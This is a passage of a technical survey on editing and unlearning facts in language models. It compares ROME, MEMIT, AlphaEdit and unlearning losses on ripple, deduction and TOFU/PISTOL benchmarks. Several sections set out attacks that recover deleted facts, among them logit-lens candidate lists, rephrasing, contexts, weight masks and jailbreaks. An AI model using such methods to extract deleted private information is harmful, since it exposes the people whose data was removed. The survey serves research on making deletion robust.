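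Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to prevent this kind of damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, compared it with older methods after 1,000 edits. Besides the usual scores, they used inputs that don't correspond to any real sentence. They took the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens at the model's input and added random noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. They then compared the model's final internal vector before and after editing:

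embedding stability = cosine similarity(h_before, h_after)

A score of 100 means the edits did not change the direction of this vector. Text stability is the same comparison for ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. The results below are for LLaMA3-8B.

| Method | Edits that succeed | Neighbourhood score | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
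| ROME | 75.1 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| RECT | 94.4 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 98.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

EVK-Edit, the paper's proposed method, is AlphaEdit with an added penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs. The task was harder for ROME because its edits were made one at a time, while the other methods' edits were made in batches of 100.

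AlphaEdit prevents the collapse seen with ROME and protects neighbours better than MEMIT, but it still lost about 13 points on the neighbourhood score. On noisy inputs it did no better than MEMIT in LLaMA3-8B but somewhat better in GPT-J (87.1 compared with 83.7). This fits its design, which protects a sample of ordinary keys.

The embedding scores are hard to interpret, though. The noisy inputs start from the edited prompts, and a successful edit should also change the model's response to nearly identical inputs. Some of the instability may therefore be generalisation. It is also unclear how far the similarity can fall before the model gives wrong answers.

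All these experiments replaced facts with various new answers, so the changes δᵢ pointed in many directions. Replacing many facts with the same refusal adds nearly the same vector each time. Overlaps between unrelated facts average about zero, so their effects partly cancel, but overlaps between closely related facts may be mostly positive. If 50 deleted facts each have an overlap of 0.02 with a fact that should stay, their combined effect on that fact is roughly one full copy of the refusal vector. Deleting many related facts may therefore damage their neighbours more than these results suggest.

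### Rephrasings and other formats

An edit should hold under rephrasing if the key stays nearly the same. Yan and colleagues tested whether it does in LLaMA-2 by changing the prompts for 100 CounterFact facts and measuring how similar the new keys were to the originals, on a scale where an unchanged key scores 1.0. Rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced similarity to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt gave values between 0.2 and 0.9, even though the subject's name stayed the same.

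The edits also succeeded less often. The table shows how often the edit's new answer was LLaMA2-7B's most probable one.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Question reworded | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Subject reworded | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Subject's tokens shuffled | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8% | 92.3% |

The results for reworded and shuffled subjects support the key-overlap account. They also matter for deletion, because more of the old output remains when an edit has less effect on a reworded subject. The results for reworded questions are harder to explain this way, because many of those questions presumably leave the subject's name unchanged. But words before the name can change its key, and later layers might use the same value differently for a different question.

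The 64 per cent score for reworded questions is much lower than many published scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, give ROME a paraphrase score of 99.6 per cent on GPT-J. The models and prompts differ, and so do the criteria for success. Wang and colleagues require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, while Yan and colleagues require it to be the most probable of all.

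An edit can also fail when the format of the prompt changes. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues edited facts using questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", then asked the model to complete "The architect of Villa Kampen is". About 70 per cent of the edits that had worked for the question failed for the completion. A user would hardly notice the difference between the two prompts, so a deletion that works for only one gives little protection.

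Yan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a small trained module that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards the edited key. A gate switches the module on only when the current token seems to belong to an edited subject. ROME's success on reworded subjects rose from 61 to 88 per cent for wordings used to train the module, and from 63 to 76 per cent for new ones, while the score for other facts fell by 1.5 points. The module's weakness for deletion is that anyone with the weights can remove it, and the edit then misses the reworded subjects again.

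### Implied facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to check whether related facts change when they should. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question follow:

- Logical generalisation: Nicholas's sibling should now be Prince.
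- Compositionality I: a question about the profession of Prince's sibling should now lead to Nicholas's profession.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should now include Nicholas, since Prince founded the company.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, should have the new sibling too.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
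- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The benchmark contains recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions for each edit. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that worked on the original prompt, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Even with these restrictions, average scores for the editing methods ranged from just 38 to 66 per cent across models. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts.

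| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Logical generalisation was hardest for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on random facts but 5.5 per cent on facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. Deleting a fact about a popular subject is also most likely to leave clues to it behind.

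Comparing these scores needs some care because each method is judged only on its own successful edits, so two methods' scores can be based on largely different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to a different type of language model and found that between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed this filter, depending on the condition.

Edited models did far better on aliases than on the other tests, answering at least 86.8 per cent correctly in every setting. This seems to conflict with the poor results for reworded subjects. One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues tested only aliases for which the model could already produce the original fact. Another is that they accepted an answer if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens, while Yan and colleagues required it to be the model's first choice.

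The results only partly fit the idea that edits miss implied facts because their keys are different. If different keys were the main problem, scores should be much lower on Compositionality II, where the question never names the edited subject, than on Compositionality I, where it does, but they are about the same. When the researchers read 200 of ROME's failures in GPT-2 XL, the model had kept its old answer in only 27 per cent. In 31 per cent it gave a reply such as "unknown", and in 42 per cent it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. An edit that missed would have left the old answer in place, so many of these failures must come from damage or from an inability to combine the new fact with others.

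A test by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a different key. They first edited a model to output that Marie's husband was Jacques, and then that Jacques's wife was Maurice. The second edit contradicts the first, so it should lower the probability the model gives to Jacques as Marie's husband. In GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer lowered that probability by 97 per cent. ROME lowered it by 0.06 per cent, and MEMIT raised it slightly. Li and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT use the subject as the key, which fits the prediction that an edit to "Jacques" won't reach "Marie". They also mention another possible cause, that language models are generally poor at reversing relations.

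*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) takes a more mechanical approach and compares success on RippleEdits with the similarity between two facts' gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights. For one output matrix and one token, the gradient is the product of an error vector e and a key k, so the similarity of two gradients before scaling is

(e₁·e₂) × (k₁·k₂)

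An edit to one fact changes the layer's output for another only if their keys overlap. For the edit to update the second fact correctly, the two facts must also need similar changes to that output. This second requirement may help explain why naming the right subject in a RippleEdits question doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Other benchmarks use longer chains of facts. MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence to answer. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, one such question might be "Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands?" Yan and colleagues cite later work showing that multi-hop questions can elicit the old fact from an edited model.

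Cohen and colleagues got the best results on RippleEdits by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. In LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The method is useful for updating facts, but it can't delete them, because the old fact returns when the prompt omits the sentence.

### Deducing a deleted fact

Ripple tests check how an edit affects facts that depend on the edited one. A more serious problem for deletion is that the deleted fact may follow from facts that remain. A model that no longer links the Space Needle to Seattle may still encode that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that Seattle hosted the fair.

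*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) used an invented family to study whether a deleted fact can be deduced from others left in the model. The fact to delete is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also stores the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier. The paper's rules treat a husband's child as his wife's, so anyone who extracts these two facts can deduce the deleted one.

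Let K be everything the model knows, U the facts that a method removes, and R a set of rules. Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. The method has deeply unlearned a fact f if

f ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

A minimal set for f is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, where every fact in the set has to be removed. If the model knew only the three facts above, there would be two minimal sets, each containing the target and a different one of the two supporting facts. Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the highest score. In this example, a method that removed only the target would have a recall of one half. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

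In larger families, more facts must be deleted to remove one, because the supporting facts may themselves follow from others. If Wyatt has a brother whose father is Xavier, deleting the name of Wyatt's father isn't enough, because it still follows from the facts about his brother. The researchers' full dataset has 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Deleting one fact can require removing more than ten.

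They trained four models on this data and tried to delete 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. The simplest was gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the target. It could remove the target alone with little damage. But no method reached 80 per cent on both recall and accuracy, averaged over the 55 facts. The best result with recall of at least 80 per cent came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, which kept only 77 per cent of the other facts. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while birthplaces, birth years and jobs survived better.

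Wu and colleagues didn't test ROME or other feed-forward editors, but their results on shared keys suggest that an edit at "Camila Flores" might accidentally damage the fact about her husband, because both facts use her key. The edit would probably not affect the fact about Wyatt's father or any direct statement that Wyatt's mother is Camila. The developer would at least have to make edits at both Camila's and Wyatt's names.

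### Clues that make a fact likely

Real facts are seldom linked by strict rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a company's chief executive. A model that has forgotten who holds the post may still know who oversees operations and signs executive decisions, which makes that person likely to be the chief executive but doesn't prove it.

Their test therefore collects the related facts that an unlearned model still accepts and measures its confidence in each. It starts from the subject of the deleted fact and follows links in a public database. A stronger language model then rates how well these facts support the deleted one. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting, and that related facts could substantially weaken it even when the model had low confidence in them.

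The method can miss clues that the database doesn't contain. The judge could also recognise a famous fact from its own training, and then wrongly decide that the unlearned model's remaining clues are enough to infer it. The researchers reduced this risk by writing the judge's instructions carefully and checking its verdicts against those of human experts.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to choose which supporting facts to delete. They worked with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. To remove from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, they also have to deal with its information about the parents, because that fact can be inferred from it.

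Their method, DUMIC, has three stages.

1. It searches for chains of facts that connect Ron to Ginny. It asks the model about each person it reaches, and also decodes names from the model's internal vectors that don't appear in the written answers.
2. It discards chains that don't support the target, as well as facts in which the model has little confidence.
3. It selects the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, where the cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it. An existing unlearning method then removes these facts and the target together.

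Suppose the model links Ron to both parents with confidence 0.9 and Ginny to both parents with confidence 0.8. Two chains then connect Ron to Ginny, one through Arthur and one through Molly. Deleting Ginny's links to both parents breaks both chains and removes a total confidence of 1.6, while deleting all four links would remove 3.4. The model would retain the facts about who Ron's parents are but lose those about Ginny's.

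Wang and colleagues report that removing the target and some of its supporting facts gave much deeper forgetting than removing only the target, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. Reading names from the model's internal vectors also revealed many chains of supporting facts that its answers alone did not. Using the model's confidence to judge which facts matter least is debatable, because a fact held with less confidence isn't necessarily less useful. The method can also protect only against the chains it finds.

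Another disadvantage of choosing the smallest set of deletions is that it leaves each chain of facts missing only one fact. A user who already knows that Ginny's father is Arthur Weasley can put this in the prompt and ask the model to name his other children.

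## Traces of the old answer inside an edited model

Most tests so far check the answers an edited model gives. But the unedited layers may still add the old answer to the residual stream, where anyone with the weights can look for it.

### Reading words from an intermediate state

A transformer converts its last internal vector into word probabilities by multiplying it by a matrix, W_U, and applying softmax. The logit lens does the same to the vector h after an earlier layer:

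P(word | h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, but by the middle layers the model's eventual answer was often among the top candidates. The post's explanation is that vectors at different depths tend to share one coordinate system, because each layer only adds to the stream.

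According to the post, the lens shows only some of the information in these vectors. In one example, GPT-2's input contains "when people say plasma" and ends with "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks that word low at the final position until the last few layers. Until then, the word must have been represented in another form or at another position.

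### Deleted facts among twenty candidates

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the lens to test deletion. They took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, all with one-token answers, and used ROME to make the model answer "dummy" instead. An attacker then compiled a list of B candidate answers and succeeded if the true answer was on it.

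Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing more than one guess. An attacker may be able to check each guess, as with a password. An attacker may also act on all of them, for example by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. And people who ask a developer to delete their phone number would hardly accept that it is gone if the model reliably produces it in a list of ten guesses.

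The researchers compiled lists of 20 candidates in three ways:

- Top words: the four most probable words under the lens at each of layers 17 to 21.
- Rising words: the two words whose probability grows most from one layer to the next, at each of ten layers. A deleted answer often rises in the middle of the network and falls again before the end.
- Rephrasing: five sampled answers to each of four rewordings of the question. This needs no access to the model's internal states.

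The true answer was on the list for 37 per cent of facts with top words, 38 per cent with rising words and 29 per cent with rephrasing. Even a single guess was right 18 per cent of the time. The edits had worked by the usual measures, with a rewrite score above 99 per cent and almost no effect on randomly chosen facts.

The table shows how these rates varied with the objective the researchers used to train ROME's new value. The last column is the fall in accuracy on neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

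| Aim of the edit | Top words | Rising words | Rephrasing | Damage to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| Answer "I don't know" | 54.9% | 55.9% | 32.8% | 3.2 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Make the true answer unlikely, for rephrasings too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |
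| Flatten the lens's predictions | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |

Editing the model to refuse left the old answer easier to find than editing it to reply "dummy", although a refusal is the more natural reply. Replacing the old answer with a false one held up best when questions were rephrased, but the true answer was nearly always still readable inside the model.

Some of these successes may be luck. For example, CounterFact includes questions about people's native languages, and a list of 20 common languages would contain most of the right answers. Running the same attacks on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much of the 38 per cent success rate comes from memory. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 18 per cent success rate with a single guess.

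MEMIT did worse than ROME. With "dummy" as the new answer, the three attacks recovered 67, 73 and 49 per cent of the CounterFact answers, and the top-words attack recovered 89 per cent on another set of questions. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers might make it more vulnerable, but also note that MEMIT's edits were weaker. MEMIT's formula makes only part of the requested change, which alone could leave some of the old output in place.

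### Deleting from the intermediate states too

The last row of the table shows the most successful defence against attacks that read the internal states. While computing the new value, the editor also maximises the entropy −Σ p log p of the lens's predictions, averaged over many of the later layers, so that no word stands out. This reduced the success rate of the rising-words attack from 38 to 2.4 per cent.

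Rephrasing the prompt still succeeded 28 per cent of the time, presumably because a reworded prompt retrieves less of the new value. Including rephrasings in the edit blocked only the exact wordings used. Other paraphrases still worked, and the attacks on internal states became more successful. More aggressive edits made rephrasing less successful, but they also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

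The effectiveness of the flattening defence also varied between models and editors. In GPT-2 XL, it reduced the top-words attack's success rate to 6 per cent, but the rising-words attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after an ordinary deletion edit. With MEMIT in GPT-J, both attacks on internal states still succeeded more than a third of the time.

Even an attack success rate of 2.4 per cent is high when the facts are private. If a developer deleted 100,000 home addresses, the attack would recover 2,400 of them, and the success of the other deletions would not help the people who live at those addresses. An attacker can also choose the method, and against the defended version of GPT-J would choose rephrasing, which succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

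### Old answers that return in context

Sometimes adding a sentence before the question brings back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they edit a model to say that the president of the United States is Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. If the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the edited model goes back to Biden.

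The test used three kinds of context: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact. The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. On the plain prompt, all three editing methods made the new answer more probable than the old one every time.

| Editor | Old answer returns after summary | After repetition | After question |
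|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

To build the test set, Xie and colleagues edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older editor, MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. These percentages therefore don't show how often edits fail in general. AlphaEdit wasn't used in that selection, so its 72.5 per cent shows that facts which return after one editor's changes tend to return after another's.

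A benchmark without this filter gives lower failure rates. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts sentences about related things before the edited prompt. For example, after an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, a question about who is in charge of developing the iPhone can bring back "Apple", and the lens shows the word gaining probability in the later layers. MEMIT's success rate was 90.9 per cent without context and 69.1 per cent after sentences containing words linked to the old answer. Park and colleagues chose those words to be as distracting as possible, so ordinary conversation should reduce the success rate less. On the same benchmark, *SUIT* (2025) reports that after sentences containing the old answer itself, AlphaEdit's edits held 88.6 per cent of the time and MEMIT's held 73.6 per cent.

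Neither study proves that the edited model retains the old fact. A model with no knowledge of the president might answer "Joe Biden" because the name was in the prompt, and one with no knowledge of Tim Cook might guess "Apple" from "iPhone". When the goal is deletion, contexts containing the old answer mainly help someone confirm a guess. Contexts with related words are a greater concern, because a user could include them without knowing the answer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still lists superficial editing among the field's unsolved problems.

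### The route through attention

Xie and colleagues also traced how the old answer returns. They ran the edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with added context, then copied single vectors from the second run into the first. Copying vectors at the end of the prompt in later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one. The effect was smaller at the subject's last token in early layers. At that position, the context weakened the new answer, but the old one still ranked below it under the lens.

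This suggests that the old answer enters the stream later, at the end of the prompt. Applying the lens before and after each component supported this, showing that feed-forward layers lowered the old answer's probability while a few late attention layers raised it sharply. When the researchers switched off the attention heads that contributed most, the old answer's average probability after ROME edits in Llama fell from 57 to 36 per cent, while the new answer's rose only from 16 to 21 per cent. These heads therefore cause part of the reversal, but other components must contribute too.

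An edit to a feed-forward layer doesn't change the weights of these heads, so it can leave a second route to the old answer open. What the heads read is less certain. Xie and colleagues split each head's output matrix into fixed directions using singular value decomposition:

head output = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

The directions uᵢ come from the weights, and the amounts λᵢ depend on the input. Using only the 5 per cent of directions in one Llama head that contributed most to the old answer, the lens ranked that answer among the top five words in 64 per cent of cases, and the new answer in 5 per cent. Removing such directions from the important heads made the old answer less likely.

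Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the old knowledge, but their experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. The heads might merely be copying the name from the prompt, which usually contained it in these tests. A copying head would also express the name through fixed directions, in amounts that depend on the input. Or the heads might be passing on information from feed-forward layers that the edit didn't touch. Storage in attention is still plausible, because Geva and colleagues found that some heads' own weights link a subject to its attribute.

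The researchers found a similar pattern after unlearning, in which they used gradient ascent to make a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget various subjects. They searched for strings of text that made the model answer questions it had refused. Late attention heads were again active, and removing the top 10 per cent of the relevant directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. This result comes from only 50 questions, all chosen because the search had succeeded on them.

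### One mask that undoes many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old answers without putting any hint in the prompt. They looked for a set of positions in the edited weight matrix that could be set to zero to undo any edit:

W_masked = W_edited ⊙ K

K contains only ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix. The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. They then applied the mask to edits it hadn't been trained on.

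In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 per cent of the layer's weights reversed 82 per cent of the unseen ROME edits. In 77 per cent of cases, the model's top answer was the same as before the edit. For MEMIT, a mask on one of the edited layers reversed 74 per cent. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the reversal rates for the two editors were between 68 and 79 per cent.

This is stronger evidence that the memory survived than an answer that returns in context. The mask wasn't trained on the test facts, so the link between subject and answer must come from the remaining weights. The held-out relearning test relies on similar logic. However, the training and test facts concerned the same ten relations, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers. The edits also wrote in false facts, and nobody has shown that a mask would undo refusals equally well.

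Holmov and colleagues think that ROME and MEMIT work by writing an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers promote over the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while ROME gave its new answers 0.87. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate dropped from 98 to 38 per cent. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also finds that attention in the middle and later layers contributes most to promoting the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppress the old one. Late attention can therefore help either answer, depending on which signal is stronger.

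### Do the stored vectors change?

Researchers can also apply the lens directly to weights, without any prompt, as Geva and colleagues did in 2020 when they turned neurons' values into rankings of words. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* uses this idea to build a benchmark, ConceptVectors. The researchers looked for value vectors whose top 200 words clearly concerned one concept, such as Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to score candidates, then read the best ones themselves. They added noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed a lot while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B.

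The test compares a vector's top words before and after unlearning:

overlap = words on both lists / words on either list

It also measures how closely the model's answers match its original ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives results for Llama 2. "Needle" is the researchers' baseline, which receives the location of the concept vector and destroys it.

| Method | Overlap of top words | Match on target concept | Match on other concepts |
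|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| MEMIT, empty answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, flattened predictions | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference barely changed the vector, even though the model had largely stopped giving its old answers. The method also changed most of the answers about other concepts, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage. MEMIT changed the vector more and did better on both sets of questions, which gives some support for editing feed-forward layers directly.

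Still, most of the vector's top words remained after MEMIT. This is unsurprising, since MEMIT makes small changes to many neurons' values at once and can alter a layer's output without rewriting any one of them. Needle did erase the vector, but the model's answers about the concept still matched its original answers about half as well as they had before the edit, because other weights also held information about the concept.

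An intact vector would matter less if no prompt activated it, so the researchers measured vector activity for ten concepts in Llama 2. On ordinary questions, the average was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference. The vectors were therefore almost as active as before, and something else kept their content out of the answers. An automated jailbreak raised the average to 3.51 in the unlearned model. The researchers take such increases as a sign that jailbreaks reverse the suppression, but the same jailbreak also raised the average to 4.02 in the original model, which had no suppression to reverse.

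In jailbreak tests on models unlearned by different methods, those treated with Needle or MEMIT leaked less of the unwanted knowledge than the rest for the same damage to other knowledge. The ten concepts tested had unusually distinct vectors, so this is a favourable case for targeted removal.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) instead checks whether unlearning affects the unwanted concept more than closely related knowledge. A method could pass that check by suppressing only the unwanted concept without removing it.

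### When a trace is usable

A word decoded from an internal vector with the logit lens may play no part in the model's answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens systematically favours some words more than the model's final output does. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the most recent input word. A common city name could therefore appear on an attacker's list because of the lens's bias, even if the model had recalled nothing.

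Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to each layer's vector:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues trained them to match the model's final predictions rather than the correct answers, which gives the correction less opportunity to learn facts the model doesn't know. They also removed the directions that most influenced the lens and found that these tended to influence the model's output too. A similar test for a deleted fact would be to strengthen the trace of "Seattle" and see whether the model starts giving that answer again. Holmov and colleagues' mask comes close to this test, since it makes the model output a hidden answer again.

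A trace can also show that a model was altered but not what was removed. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect from a model's outputs whether it has been through unlearning, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten material. An attacker could use this to choose which models to examine, but detecting unlearning isn't evidence that the forgotten material survives.

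Finding no trace is even weaker evidence. The logit lens can miss information that a tuned lens, or a trained probe like Guo and colleagues', would detect. The problem is worse when the editor has optimised against the measurement. Flattening the lens's predictions removes the words an attacker would read with that lens, but the lens is then no longer an independent check on the deletion.

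## Editing and unlearning methods on the same facts

Edits often leave traces of the old answer, but a developer with a deletion request still has to choose some method. The usual alternative to editing is to train the model to forget. Since 2025, several research groups have applied both approaches to the same facts in the same models.

### Training a model to forget

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It minimises

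−Loss(forget)

so that each step makes the answers in the forget set less likely. This method has no natural stopping point. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. In ordinary training, the push on the right token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent uses the same factor with the opposite sign, so it pushes hardest when the answer is already nearly gone. If training continues, the model can lose the ability to write coherent text. Shankar and colleagues add that gradient ascent doesn't retrace the original training backwards. It takes the weights along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

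Two variants add a term that protects other knowledge. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. KL minimisation penalises changes in the model's predictions there:

−Loss(forget) + the average of KL(original ‖ current) over the retain set

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of predictions agree and increases the more they differ. The KL term preserves the original model's uncertainty as well as its answers. Both variants keep the unlimited forgetting term, so the outcome depends heavily on the learning rate and when training stops.

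Refusal training gives the model a new answer to learn:

Loss(forget questions answered with "I don't know") + Loss(retain)

This loss can't fall below zero, so training settles down. But the formula doesn't mention the old answer, which may stay likely once the model has started to give it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the two answers. Let r be an answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. DPO minimises

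log(1 + (r_old / r_refusal)^β)

where β controls how strongly the loss responds to the comparison. Only the ratio matters, so training can succeed by making refusals far more likely while the old answer hardly changes.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the refusal and keeps the penalty:

(2/β) log(1 + r_old^β)

The resulting push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r standing for r_old. This factor is one at the start and shrinks towards zero as the old answer becomes unlikely. With β = 1, it is about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was. NPO therefore slows down where gradient ascent speeds up, but it needs the original model's probabilities to calculate r. SimNPO avoids this by using the answer's current probability p, adjusted for its length of n tokens. In its simplest form, the loss is

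(2/β) log(1 + p^(β/n))

Developers can add a retain term to either method.

### What editors need instead

In ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, as in refusal training, the developer chooses a new answer, whereas in gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO the developer specifies only what should become less likely. The three editing methods change only the output matrices of one or a few feed-forward layers, while unlearning can change every weight.

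Editing and unlearning methods also need different data. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, point out that editing methods need each fact broken down into subject, relation and object, which rules them out for a forget set of novels or news articles. Unlearning methods can train on raw text, but most need a retain set. Editing methods normally protect keys taken from general text instead, and Li and colleagues warn that this may make comparisons unfair to the editing methods.

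The speed advantage usually attributed to editing over unlearning depends on the implementation. In Batorski and colleagues' tests on one graphics processor, the editors took less than a minute to delete 5 per cent of a set of questions, while most unlearning methods took between two and four. Lin and colleagues' editor, ZeroUnlearn, took about two and a half minutes to delete 10 facts and more than three hours to delete 1,000, because most of the work is extracting keys and values for each fact.

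Three other editors in these comparisons do not rewrite feed-forward memories as ROME does. WISE stores edits in a separate side memory of weights and retrieves them when they seem relevant to a question. GRACE keeps its edits in an added codebook of keys and values. IKE puts examples of the new answer into the prompt and changes no weights. All three leave the original memory intact, so anyone who holds the model can recover it by removing what was added.

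### TOFU and PISTOL

Researchers often use invented facts so that they know exactly what the model learned and when. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about authors who don't exist. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 5 or 10 per cent. They also train a reference model on only the remaining authors, to show what perfect unlearning would produce. TOFU also includes 217 real-world questions whose answers models learn in pretraining. PISTOL has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, with facts linked in a network.

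Several measures recur in the results:

- Answer overlap, or ROUGE, is roughly the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer.
- The truth ratio divides the typical probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length.
- Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.
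- Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores for retained authors, real authors and world facts. One score near zero pulls the whole mean towards zero.

A pass on forget quality means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models in a single measure.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues compared five editors with four unlearning methods. They deleted 40 of TOFU's real-world facts from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on PISTOL's contracts, then deleted 20 of the dataset's answers. The table shows answer overlap. Their "DPO" baseline is labelled refusal training here because their formula for it contains no preference comparison.

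| Method | Real facts, to forget | Real facts, to keep | Contracts, to forget | Contracts, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
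| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
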